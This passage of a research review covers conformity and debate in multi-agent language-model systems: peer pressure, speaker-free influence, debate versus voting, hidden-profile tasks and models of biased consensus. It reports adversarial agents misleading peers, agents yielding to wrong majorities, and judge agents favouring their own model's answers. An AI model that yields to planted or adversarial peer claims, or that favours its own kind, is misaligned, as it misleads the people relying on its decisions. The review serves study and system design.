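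A model could show this pattern without any special sensitivity to meaning. Suppose that unanimous peers always multiply the odds of their answer by nine. An option the model chooses 40% of the time then rises to 86%, a gain of 46 points. An option it chooses 1% of the time rises only to 8%, and one it chooses once in 10,000 trials stays below 0.1%. The same multiplier adds the most percentage points when the model is nearly undecided. If this carries over to the settlement case, peers could easily sway an agent torn between settling and escalating but would rarely sway one that finds escalation absurd. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still move a model far from its initial position through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this, since every trial was a new conversation.

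The participants in that experiment always agreed with one another. When peers disagree, how they split matters more than how many there are. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o constructed answers from four peers. Its accuracy was 5.6% when none of the peers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. The biggest jump came when the wrong side lost its majority. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with five peers, some of whom were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two of these adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed at three. Among AI judges in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), 96.3% of the verdicts that changed after the judges saw the other votes moved toward the majority. If all members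 of a group yield like this, the group can settle on an answer that few of them favoured at first.

Agents do not always yield more when they face more opponents. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), agents changed their beliefs more often when facing one persuader than when facing two, and the rate rose again with three or four.

### Who the peers are and how they argue

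In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had twelve open-weight models answer questions from nine tasks after seven peers had all given the same wrong answer. They kept that answer the same across conditions and changed only how the peers were labelled. With no labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. In the 1990 experiment on people that inspired this design, the corresponding figures were 32%, 58% and 8%, so sharing a group with the peers had a much smaller effect on the models.

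Even arbitrary group labels affected how often models yielded. Models assigned to "Group Blue" in the prompt followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. They were also less likely to follow a majority from another model family (6.9%), but labelling the peers as human made no significant difference (11.8%). Yielding was highest when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group. A composite AI system made of copies of one model resembles this condition if the agents are told that they are copies.

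Allies also affected the models differently than they affect people. In Asch's experiments, one confederate who gave the right answer cut the error rate from about 32% to 5.5%. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, an ally from the majority's group made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's group and the ally from the other group, yielding increased to 21.4%. Adding one dissenting agent to protect against a wrong consensus could therefore strengthen that consensus, depending on how the prompt labels the dissenter.

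Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved yielding to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the group effects were no longer significant. Step-by-step reasoning may help less when peers give reasons for their answers. Ko and colleagues used adversaries that argued for wrong answers, and found that a reasoning model was about as susceptible as the others.

Ko and colleagues also varied the adversaries' ability and the length of their arguments. Adversaries built on a stronger model misled the deciding agent more often. Similarity to the deciding agent also seemed to matter, because Qwen2.5-14B sometimes misled an agent from its own family more than GPT-4o did. Accuracy also fell as a single adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Longer arguments usually contain more reasons, so this result does not show that length alone persuades.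 In *Who Flips?* (2026), models were more likely to hold their position against more confident counterarguments, so sounding confident does not seem to be enough to persuade them either. They changed position more often when they had expressed uncertainty in their first answer.

Even an irrelevant detail can affect whom a model follows. Bito and colleagues showed six models an invented history in which a group had repeatedly backed one speaker. Four of the six then followed that speaker more. In three of the six, some of the influence extended to a different speaker who wore the same colour of shirt.

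### The speaker-free floor

A standard conformity prompt both mentions other participants and repeats an answer several times, so either could cause the model to switch to that answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by removing the speakers. They replaced six lines in which numbered people each give the answer with six lines that state only "The answer is B."

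Hu and Qu tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Each model answered once, saw the inserted lines and answered again. The lines always gave whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely. Hu and Qu set the models to always choose their most probable answer, so random sampling could not cause a switch. They measured how many right answers became wrong.

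When the second prompt only asked the model to double-check, 10.3% of right answers became wrong. Six neutral lines, such as a reminder to read the question carefully, raised this to 19.7%. Six lines stating the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone raised it to 66.5%, which Hu and Qu call the speaker-free floor. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and giving those people names and a conversational tone brought it back to 66.8%. Only lines attributed to a panel of expert professors clearly exceeded the floor, at 79.4%.

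The floor stayed at 65.9% when each line used different wording, so the models weren't reacting to exact repetition. For two of the models, it was 75.4% when they answered without seeing any options, so the letter "B" was not the cause. When the lines named an option that did not exist, the rate fell to 15.2%. When six lines with no speaker stated the right answer instead, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers.

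Hu and Qu think models treat an inserted answer as evidence and give it more or less weight depending on how it looks. In a test on two of the models, the inserted answer changed between 85% and 99% of right answers, whether it was a bare statement or was attributed to a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference. Describing the same lines as an unrelated random string cut the rate to 52%. On this account, most of what looks like peer pressure is informational influence that does not require a particular source.

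Even with no speaker named, the model may attribute the answer to the user, whose message contains it. Hu and Qu partly address this by putting the same answer in sources that are not people in the conversation. The rates were 80.4% for a retrieved reference, 74.8% for an unknown web page and 67.7% for a corrupted log file. A stronger objection is that deleting the speaker also turns an opinion into a statement of fact. "Person 1: The answer is B" reports a view that could be mistaken, while "The answer is B" presents it as true. That would explain why numbered people had less effect than no speaker at all, and subtracting the speaker-free rate could therefore understate what peers contribute. The models tested without a speaker are also small. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not include a speaker-free condition for the frontier models, so these experiments don't show how much of their 49-point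 shift would remain without the participants.

The objection applies to some of the earlier results more than others. BenchForm has no speaker-free condition, so its rates mix the effect of the text with the effect of the peers. The objection is much weaker for comparisons that keep the text of the answers constant. The model saw the same peer opinions whether the ballot was named or secret, and whether the peers were labeled same-group or other-group, so the effect of the text should be present on both sides of each comparison and cannot explain the difference.

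It matters to the designer whether an agent escalated a dispute because of a peer or because of a sentence it read, since the designer might otherwise count repeated text as independent support. In one of Hu and Qu's tests, a single unattributed line changed 91.6% of right answers, compared with 62.7% for six lines from six differently named speakers. Four agents that quote the same paragraph of a briefing could have a similar effect on a fifth, even though they have only one piece of evidence.

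### Instability, persuasion and what is left

The floor concerns what happens when an answer appears in the prompt. An agent may also change its answer because its own answers are unstable or because a peer gives a good reason. Hao and colleagues used their three conditions (no peers, peers' answers, and peers' answers with reasoning) to separate these causes in 5,200 cases. In each case, one copy of GPT-4o answered one question.

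They assigned each case to the first cause that could account for it. Among the cases in which the answer changed under at least one condition, the agent changed its answer when alone in 1,923 (55%), which they treated as instability. In another 960 (27%), it kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's after seeing what the peers had chosen, which they call strict conformity. In 487 (14%), it kept its answer in both of those conditions and adopted a peer's only after reading the reasoning, which looks like persuasion.

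Of those 487 changes, 146 corrected an error and 166 introduced one. In a separate test on cases chosen because they seemed vulnerable, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when a single peer merely stated it, 78.2% when the peer added text that sounded like reasoning but solved nothing, and 87.0% when the peer added a plausible but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to adopt the wrong answer when it came with the empty reasoning than when the peer merely stated it.

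Two methods estimate how much of the apparent conformity remains after controlling for instability. The first subtracts the share of answers that agents changed alone from the share they changed after seeing their peers' choices. The difference is 9.9 points, or 21% of the second share. The other method, strict conformity, gives 39%. The estimates differ mainly because seeing peers' choices can also keep an agent from changing its answer. In 581 cases, an agent changed its answer alone but kept it after seeing the others' choices, and subtraction offsets these cases against some of those in which agents yielded. Neither figure is exact. Strict conformity excludes unstable agents that would have yielded anyway, and it includes some random changes that happened to match a peer's answer.

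The next table subtracts each study's control from its result. Hao and colleagues count every changed answer, while Hu and Qu count only right answers that became wrong, so the table shows how much each control removes but not which model yields more.

| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Above answering again alone | Above the same text with no speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real peers' answers (Hao and colleagues) | 46.9% | 9.9 points | Not tested |
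| Numbered people (Hu and Qu) | 57.4% | 47.1 points | −9.1 points |
| Named, conversational peers (Hu and Qu) | 66.8% | 56.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Panel of experts (Hu and Qu) | 79.4% | 69.1 points | 12.9 points |

Between a fifth and two fifths of the changes in GPT-4o's answers remain after controlling for instability. In the small models, most of the effect remains after that control, but almost none of it depends on ordinary speakers. Even with the expert panel, only 16% of the total effect depends on having a speaker. The two sets of figures come from different models and questions, so multiplying them would not give a valid share of "true" conformity.

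The remaining conformity can be reduced, but the available methods are imprecise. Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers, which cut Llama3-70B's conformity rate in the Trust protocol from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. Hao and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged independence in the fifth of cases where an agent seemed most likely to follow its peers. Agents then adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, without a detectable gain in accuracy. Doing better would require a way to identify which peers are right, and a choice between settling and escalating has no known correct answer to check them against.

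## Whether debate improves the answer

An agent that changes its answer to match its peers may be fixing a mistake or making one. On questions with known answers, researchers can tell which by comparing groups that talk with groups that don't. In most of these tests, a vote among agents that never communicated was about as accurate as a debate, or more accurate. Discussion can help more when members hold different information, although groups of models then use only part of what they collectively know.

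### The debate algorithm

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed the procedure that later experiments took as their starting point:

1. Several copies of one model answer a question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. Each copy receives the others' latest responses in its prompt.
3. Each copy writes an updated response, using the others as advice.
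4. The exchange and revision repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

In one of their examples, two agents calculate how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 225, and the other correctly answers 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent fixes its number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After another exchange, it also answers 595.

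Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic, accuracy was 81.8% with debate, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On school word problems, it was 85.0% with debate, 77.0% for a single agent and 81.0% for a majority vote. Debate also made biographies of computer scientists more accurate. Sometimes the group reached the right answer after every agent had started with a wrong one, a case in which a vote on the opening answers would have failed.

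The evidence that debate beats a single agent was stronger than the evidence that it beats a vote. The two mathematics tests used 100 questions each, and on word problems debate scored four points higher than voting, a difference of about one standard error. The comparison also gave debate an advantage, because three agents produce three responses for a vote but at least six for a debate. A fairer test would have let more agents vote.

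### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of debate by counting the votes of five agents before any exchange and again after debate. They used seven benchmarks and nine versions of debate, which differed in length and in who saw whose answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, average accuracy was 72% for a single agent, 74% for the best version of debate and 77% for the vote without debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

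For Qwen, the gap between voting and debate comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the version of debate that did best overall scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both average about 73%. For Llama, voting stays ahead even when arithmetic is excluded.

The method used to extract answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues extracted Qwen's answers to word problems with the software from Du's experiments, debate scored 75% and voting 67%. When they told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate 89%. The older software had marked many correct answers wrong. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from producing answers that the software could extract more easily, but this test doesn't show how much, because it used a different model from Du's.

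Larger models gave similar results. On all four benchmarks tested, a team of three GPT-4 agents scored within about one percentage point of its no-debate score after one round of debate. When Choi and colleagues gave Qwen agents different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, for medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On word problems, a team with personas scored 94% by voting and at most 89% by debating.

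### Why neutral exchange adds nothing

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which agents count answers. Each agent has some points on every option, and its chance of choosing an option is that option's share of its points. After each round, it adds one point to an option for every agent that chose it, including itself. (In statistical terms, the points are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and the agent makes a Bayesian update.)

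Suppose an agent has A points in total and a chance p of answering correctly, so pA of its points are on the right answer. It then sees n answers. If the agents who gave them also have an average chance p of being right, it can expect np of those answers to be correct. Its expected new chance is

(pA + np) / (A + n) = p

The agents' accuracy is what mathematicians call a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A single debate may raise or lower it, but over many debates the changes cancel out.

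If three agents each have three points on the right answer and two on a wrong one, each has a 60% chance of being right. The table gives the possible results of their first exchange.

| Right opening answers | Chance of this happening | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

Weighted by how often each row occurs, the new chance averages exactly 60%. A majority vote on the opening answers does better, because it is right whenever at least two agents are:

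0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Voting therefore adds 4.8 points without any discussion. If the agents exchange answers and answer again before voting, the group is right 64.2% of the time, slightly less than without the exchange. The exchange makes the agents more likely to be right or wrong together, so they are less likely to cancel out one another's errors. If each agent instead copies one of the three opening answers at random, it is still right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls further, to 61.1%.

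Copying can also make debate look useful when it isn't. If every agent adopts the majority's answer, each one is right 64.8% of the time instead of 60%. A comparison with a single agent will show an improvement, but a vote on the opening answers would have produced the same decision.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the answers an agent sees are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This holds for identical agents that all see one another, but it can fail in a mixed team or when agents see only some of their peers. The second is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. This assumption matters more, because the purpose of debate is to exchange reasons. An agent that could tell a valid calculation from a faulty one would give more weight to right answers, and its expected accuracy would rise. Because the theorem assumes that reasons make no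 difference, only experiments can show whether they do.

Choi and colleagues tracked the average agent's accuracy over five rounds and found that it was mostly flat, as the model predicts, with some exceptions. On formal logic, for example, the average Qwen agent's accuracy fell from 49% to 40%. The first exchange may also have lowered accuracy, but the curves would not show this because they seem to start after it. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic problems right, while the average debating agent got only 54% in round one, a larger drop than a neutral exchange would cause.

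One experiment biased debate toward correct answers by having any agent that gave the right answer keep it for the remaining rounds. In five-round debates, this raised Qwen's average accuracy across the seven benchmarks from 71% to 83%, but the method requires already knowing the answers. In a practical alternative, agents sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer. This raised accuracy to about 76%, which was no better than taking a vote before the debate.

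Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the three agents is right only 40% of the time and all choose between the same two options, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Discussion would be most valuable in this case, if a minority with a good argument could persuade the rest.

### Teams of unequal members

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether stronger agents improve weaker agents' answers. They formed ten combinations of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (strongest to weakest). They gave each team common-sense questions, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and school word problems, and compared votes before and after two rounds of debate.

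Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in the other nine. On common-sense questions, all ten teams lost between 0.8 and 8.0 points. On word problems, six of the ten improved. The largest loss and the largest gain were both on MMLU, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0% and a team with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

That gain suggests that a minority of agents can sometimes improve the majority's answers. However, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on the same test, so the debate recovered only part of what the team lost by giving the weaker agents equal votes. The same is true of every mixed team that had a single GPT-4o-mini agent and gained from debate. A designer who knew which model was best would have gotten better results by using it alone.

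Across the teams, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Promising agents a payoff for correct answers did not reduce the harmful changes. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign that a tendency to please does not fully explain them, although the promise would not help an agent that cannot tell which answer is correct.

### Debate against solitary revision

Debate shows each agent its peers' answers and also gives it another attempt at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* separates these two influences using teams of ten identical agents over three rounds. In debate, each agent reads the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In isolated self-correction, each agent sees only its own previous answer and a request to reconsider, and the ten answers are put to a vote at the end. In the third condition, a noise control, each agent reads reasoning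 about unrelated problems. The tests were GSM-Hard, which consists of word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult questions mostly from science and mathematics.

| Test and model | Debate | Self-correction | Noise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
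| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, though both of Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), mainly because every agent had to read what nine others wrote. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, even reasoning about unrelated problems helped more than reasoning about the problem at hand. The unrelated text was coherent mathematics, so agents may have picked up useful methods from it.

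The largest gap in the table is also the least reliable, because some of the 20.7% may reflect answers that were cut off. Ministral's responses on GSM-Hard were limited to 350 tokens, and reading peers' responses made them longer. The same limit had made 82% of Ministral's answers on MMLU-Hard unusable, so the researchers raised it to 1,024 tokens there.

The GSM-Hard results also complicate the idea that voting produces most of the improvement. Qwen's ten opening answers included a correct one on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. After revising alone, the team reached 61.0%, so most of the improvement came from trying again. The opening prompt had limited the reasoning to four lines, which may be why a second attempt helped so much.

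These figures come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which were instructed to debate without roles or a moderator. In a preliminary run with a 32-billion-parameter model, agents adopted the most common answer even more often. The most capable current models might behave differently if they are better at recognising a good argument.

### Hidden profiles

In all of these experiments, every agent had the same question and the same information. A hidden-profile task instead divides the evidence among group members, who can identify the best option only by combining what they know. Social psychologists designed such tasks because groups tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows.

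Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, had four agents choose where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, that East Town has a shelter and lies through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the road to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
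- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- The truck has reported a fire that is blocking all traffic.

The first two facts together rule out West City, and the last two rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach on foot. No single fact rules out a town, and the agents do not know that their information differs.

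The researchers ran this scenario and two similar ones 30 times each with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and let the agents talk for 15 rounds. They measured the share of agents that chose correctly.

| Information each agent had | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts and one private fact | 1.1% | 20.0% |
| All the facts | 43.3% | 68.9% |

GPT-4.1 groups with divided information improved a great deal but still did less than half as well as a single agent with all the facts (43.3%). Groups of the other five models tested also fell short of a fully informed single agent. The loss from dividing the facts is larger when measured against GPT-4.1 groups in which every agent had all of them, which reached 68.9%, about 49 points higher than the groups with divided information. In the North Hill scenario, agents rose only from zero to 3.3%. Li and colleagues had included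 a fact in that scenario about elderly people and children needing help to walk, which they expected to draw agents away from the right answer.

The rise from 1.1% to 20.0% is hard to explain by counting answers, because almost none were right at the start. Agents that only copied one another would have stayed near 1%, and a vote would have failed, so discussion improved accuracy in a way that voting could not. But agents could have improved simply by losing confidence in the misleading choice, since random guessing among three places would be right a third of the time. A matched control in which agents worked alone would show how much of the rise came from the peers' facts.

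The fully informed groups are the best evidence here that discussion can help capable models even when they all have the same information. If four agents are each right 43.3% of the time and their errors fall independently and equally on the two wrong options, their most common answer is right about 49% of the time. After discussion, the agents reached 68.9%. The 49% estimate is rough because it pools three scenarios of different difficulty, and some of the gain could again come from more time to think. Even so, the gain shows that the results for small models on exam questions may not apply to stronger models weighing several facts.

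Human groups did roughly as well on these tasks. Li and colleagues put 96 people into 24 groups of four and gave them 15 minutes to chat, with a bonus for a right answer and another if the whole group was right. Each scenario had only eight groups, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers also varied how cooperative the agents were told to be. Cooperative agents tended to seek agreement instead of information, while agents told to contradict one another brought out more perspectives but had more trouble agreeing.

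### When discussion adds information

A message gives an agent new information if it contains a fact the agent lacks or an argument whose validity the agent can check. The dam and the river level are examples of such facts, and the gem calculation that showed an agent its mistake is an example of such an argument. If an agent instead moves toward an answer that a copy with the same file gave without reasons, the answer gains support without the group learning anything new.

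In the settlement case, five identical agents with the same file should usually rate the case separately and then vote. If the first attempt is rushed, each agent should have time to reconsider alone. If one agent has the intelligence reports and another has the draft agreement, a vote without discussion would leave most of the evidence unused. The hidden-profile results suggest giving every agent all the documents where possible. Where secrecy or length prevents this, the agents should share their facts before any of them states a preference, though none of these experiments tested that order.

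The accuracy results apply more directly to factual questions within a dispute, such as whether the other side has moved its troops, than to how the agents should weigh risks and concessions.

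## How a shared leaning becomes a collective bias

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can still compare a group's decision with what its members preferred when alone. If each member leans slightly toward one option and the group becomes almost unanimous for it, the group has reached a biased consensus. In simple experiments, this happens when agents respond strongly enough to one another. How strongly they respond depends heavily on the model. Sometimes a group settles on the option its members liked less.

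### A spin model of debate

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains biased consensus with a spin model, a tool that physicists developed to describe magnets. Each atom in a magnet points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours, while heat makes it flip at random. In Okawa's version, the atoms are agents that choose between two options, +1 and −1. In every later round they see the others' choices and choose again. The model uses these quantities:

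- m(t) is the average choice in round t, or the share of agents choosing +1 minus the share choosing −1. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone chooses +1.
- h is an agent's preference based on the merits of the question, and γ is the strength of its bias toward one option.
- λ is conformity, the pull that each visible peer exerts on an agent, and z̄ is the average number of peers an agent can see.
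- T is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its output.

The average choice in the next round is

m(t+1) = tanh[(λz̄m(t) + h ± γ/2) / T] + η(t)

The sign before γ/2 is plus if the bias favours +1 and minus if it favours −1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, converts any number into a value between −1 and 1, rising steeply near zero and flattening toward the ends. The last term, η(t), is random variation, which shrinks as the group grows. Okawa derives from this equation that a group can turn a weak bias into near-unanimity when λz̄/T is greater than about 1.

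A simpler version shows where the threshold comes from. Let h now stand for everything that an agent would prefer alone, let J stand for the total pull of its peers (λz̄/T), and ignore random variation. The group settles where

m = tanh(h + Jm)

With h = 0.05, an agent that ignores its peers chooses the favoured option 52.5% of the time. The table shows how that share changes as the agents keep exchanging choices.

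| J | Opening | After 2 exchanges | After 4 exchanges | After 7 exchanges | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 54% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 52.5% | 57% | 62% | 68% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 52.5% | 62% | 77% | 92% | 94% |

While m is small, tanh barely changes its input, so each exchange adds a change equal to J times the previous one. With J = 0.5, each change is half the one before. Since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, the group's margin doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 and stops there. With J = 1.5, each change is at first larger than the one before, and the growth ends only because m cannot exceed 1. The threshold is at J = 1 because the changes stop shrinking at that value.

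Above the threshold, the members' bias has little effect on the size of the final majority. With J = 1.5 and no bias, about 93% of choices still end up on one side, and chance determines which. A bias of 0.05 adds only one percentage point to that majority, but it makes the favoured side more likely to win.

A group can still settle against the option that every member slightly prefers when alone. At J = 1.5, this happens when the group starts below a tipping point at m ≈ −0.10, where support for that option is 45%. The group then settles at m ≈ −0.83, with only about 8% of choices going to the preferred option.

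Small groups often start below the tipping point by chance. If five agents each have a 52.5% chance of choosing the favoured option, a majority opens against it about 45% of the time, and even a 3–2 split against it leaves it with only 40% support. With J unchanged, the chance of opening below the tipping point falls to about 7% for 101 agents and about one in a million for 1,001. Five agents that all lean slightly toward settling could therefore become nearly unanimous for escalation because of chance variation in their opening answers, although random variation in later rounds could still move them back toward settling.

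### Testing the model

Okawa first used questions with no correct answer. In one task, agents chose between the symbols O and I. In the other, they read a short scenario and assigned a job, such as arranging food and drinks, to Jane or John. Okawa could create a leaning of a chosen size by adding a fixed amount to the score a model gives to one answer. The agents saw one another's choices but no reasons.

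At low temperatures, groups of GPT-4.1 Nano or Llama 3.1 405B agents became nearly unanimous even when the added leaning was weak, but they stayed divided at higher temperatures. Llama agents with a moderate bias reached near-complete consensus within a few rounds. Letting each agent see fewer peers also weakened the consensus, as the equation predicts. The paper is inconsistent about whether seeing one another's confidence makes agents conform more (main text) or less (a figure caption).

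Temperature also affects an agent that has no peers, which complicates the temperature results. In the equation, T divides both the agent's own preference and the pull of the group. A lone agent that chooses the favoured option 52.5% of the time at T = 1 would choose it 73% of the time at T = 0.1. A near-unanimous final round at a low temperature could therefore come partly from each of the five or ten agents becoming more predictable on its own. The change between the first and last rounds is better evidence of group influence, though confirming it would take a matched control in which agents decide alone.

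Okawa estimated λ for each model from how its groups changed between rounds. DeepSeek V3 had the highest value, and the Llama models had positive values and little gender bias of their own. The GPT models had negative values, which Okawa interprets as a sign of weak conformity. Taken literally, a negative λ means that agents tend to move away from the majority, so such a group cannot amplify a bias through conformity. The strong consensus among GPT-4.1 Nano agents at low temperatures may therefore come mostly from each agent's own preference.

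Okawa also tried two realistic tasks. In the first, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents acted as financial advisers. Each proposed five assets for a $10,000 investment, then revised the portfolio over seven rounds after reading the others' proposals. At a temperature of 0.1, the agents converged on portfolios concentrated in US assets within one or two exchanges, and they showed the same pattern with technology companies. Bias here means the share of the money in US assets, a rough measure because an unbiased global portfolio would also hold many of them. Okawa measured returns over only about five weeks, which is weak evidence of whether the bias cost money.

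In the second task, six copies of GPT-3.5 judged pairs of answers, one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. At low temperatures, the judges quickly united in favour of their own model's answers and agreed less with human raters than at higher temperatures. By this outside standard, their consensus was measurably worse as well as more uniform. Groups of GPT-4 judges also came to favour GPT-4's answers.

### Why mixing models softens the threshold

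When a group mixes different models, Okawa's equation averages a separate tanh curve for each agent. The models respond most sharply at different values of m, so the averaged curve is less steep than a single one and fewer agents switch at the same time. If all agents have h = 0.05, but half have J = 1.5 and half ignore their peers (J = 0), the average J is 0.75, which is below the threshold. The group then settles at 59% support for the favoured option, compared with 94% if every agent had J = 1.5.

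Combining models that lean in opposite directions may not prevent a one-sided consensus. If half the agents have h = 0.05, half have h = −0.05 and all have J = 1.5, about 93% of choices still end up on one side, although chance determines which side. The mix would prevent this only if each half chose its own favourite at least 79% of the time when alone. A designer who wants to avoid biased consensus should therefore look for models that respond less to their peers, as well as models with different opinions.

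Okawa tested mixing models on the simple choices, using groups of three at a temperature of 1.2. When all three agents were copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek V3), the final value of m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on the model and the added leaning. With one agent from each model, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Some of this narrowing is due to averaging, because a group that combines models with different leanings will usually have a result between theirs. The equation predicted the mixed groups' results closely, even though Okawa had estimated its parameters only from the single-model groups.

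On the realistic tasks, Okawa mixed temperatures instead of models, and the gains were small. The investment agents' bias score was 0.918 when all ran at a temperature of 1.5, and 0.898 when they ran at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The judges' score fell from 0.895 to 0.876 with mixed temperatures. Returns and agreement with human raters also rose slightly. If the paper's margins of error are standard errors, none of these differences is more than about 1.5 times its standard error. The results also don't show how mixing different models would affect a realistic task.

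### Group size

In Okawa's equation, the pull of peers is proportional to the number an agent can see, so doubling the group doubles J. This is probably too simple for current models, since Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that going from five peers to ten made little difference. But group size can change the outcome even when each agent meets only one peer at a time.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a naming game. Two agents drawn at random from a population each pick one of two words without seeing the other's pick. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Flint and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the amounts as 100 and 50. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. The prompt tells it to maximise its own points, and doesn't mention a larger population or ask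 for a general consensus.

Each population consisted of copies of one of four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 (from Microsoft) or QwQ-32B (a Qwen model from Alibaba). Running thousands of agents directly would have cost too much, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for each of the 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models.

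In populations of 24, Flint and colleagues found three kinds of difference between what agents preferred at first and what the population chose:

- Interaction amplified a bias. With the words "American" and "Mexican", agents initially favoured "Mexican", and populations converged on it more often than individual agents had picked it.
- Interaction created a bias. With "White" and "African", agents had no initial preference, yet populations tended to converge on "African".
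- Interaction reversed a bias. With "straight" and "gay", agents initially favoured "straight", but populations tended to converge on "gay". For Llama, this happened only with six or more agents.

The direction also depended on the model. The four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT and Llama populations converged on "his".

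Okawa's equation can produce amplification, but it cannot regularly produce a collective bias from unbiased agents or reverse the bias agents start with. In that model, peers influence an agent equally strongly in either direction, so unbiased agents should end on each side about half the time. In the naming game, an agent's recent history can affect it more strongly when it favors one word than when it favors the other. For example, agents might pick word A 55% of the time at first. After five encounters in which everyone used A, they repeat it 80% of the time, but after five in which everyone used B, they repeat B 95% of the time. B can then win even though agents initially favored A, and a test of their initial preferences would not reveal this.

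Larger populations made the outcome more predictable. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the table gives the chance that a population reaching consensus chose "African".

| Agents | Chance of converging on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In small populations, a few early matches can lead the group to agree on either word. In large ones, chance differences between pairs of agents average out, and the lopsided response determines the result. The population size needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Large Llama populations did not always reach consensus for two of the eleven word pairs.

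Chance would often still affect the outcome in a composite AI system of three to ten agents, so a single run would reveal little. Small trials can also make a bias look milder than it will be at full scale. Tests of the GPT-4o agents in groups of three would show a split of about 60 to 40, while groups of 1,000 would choose the same word every time.

### Agreement drift

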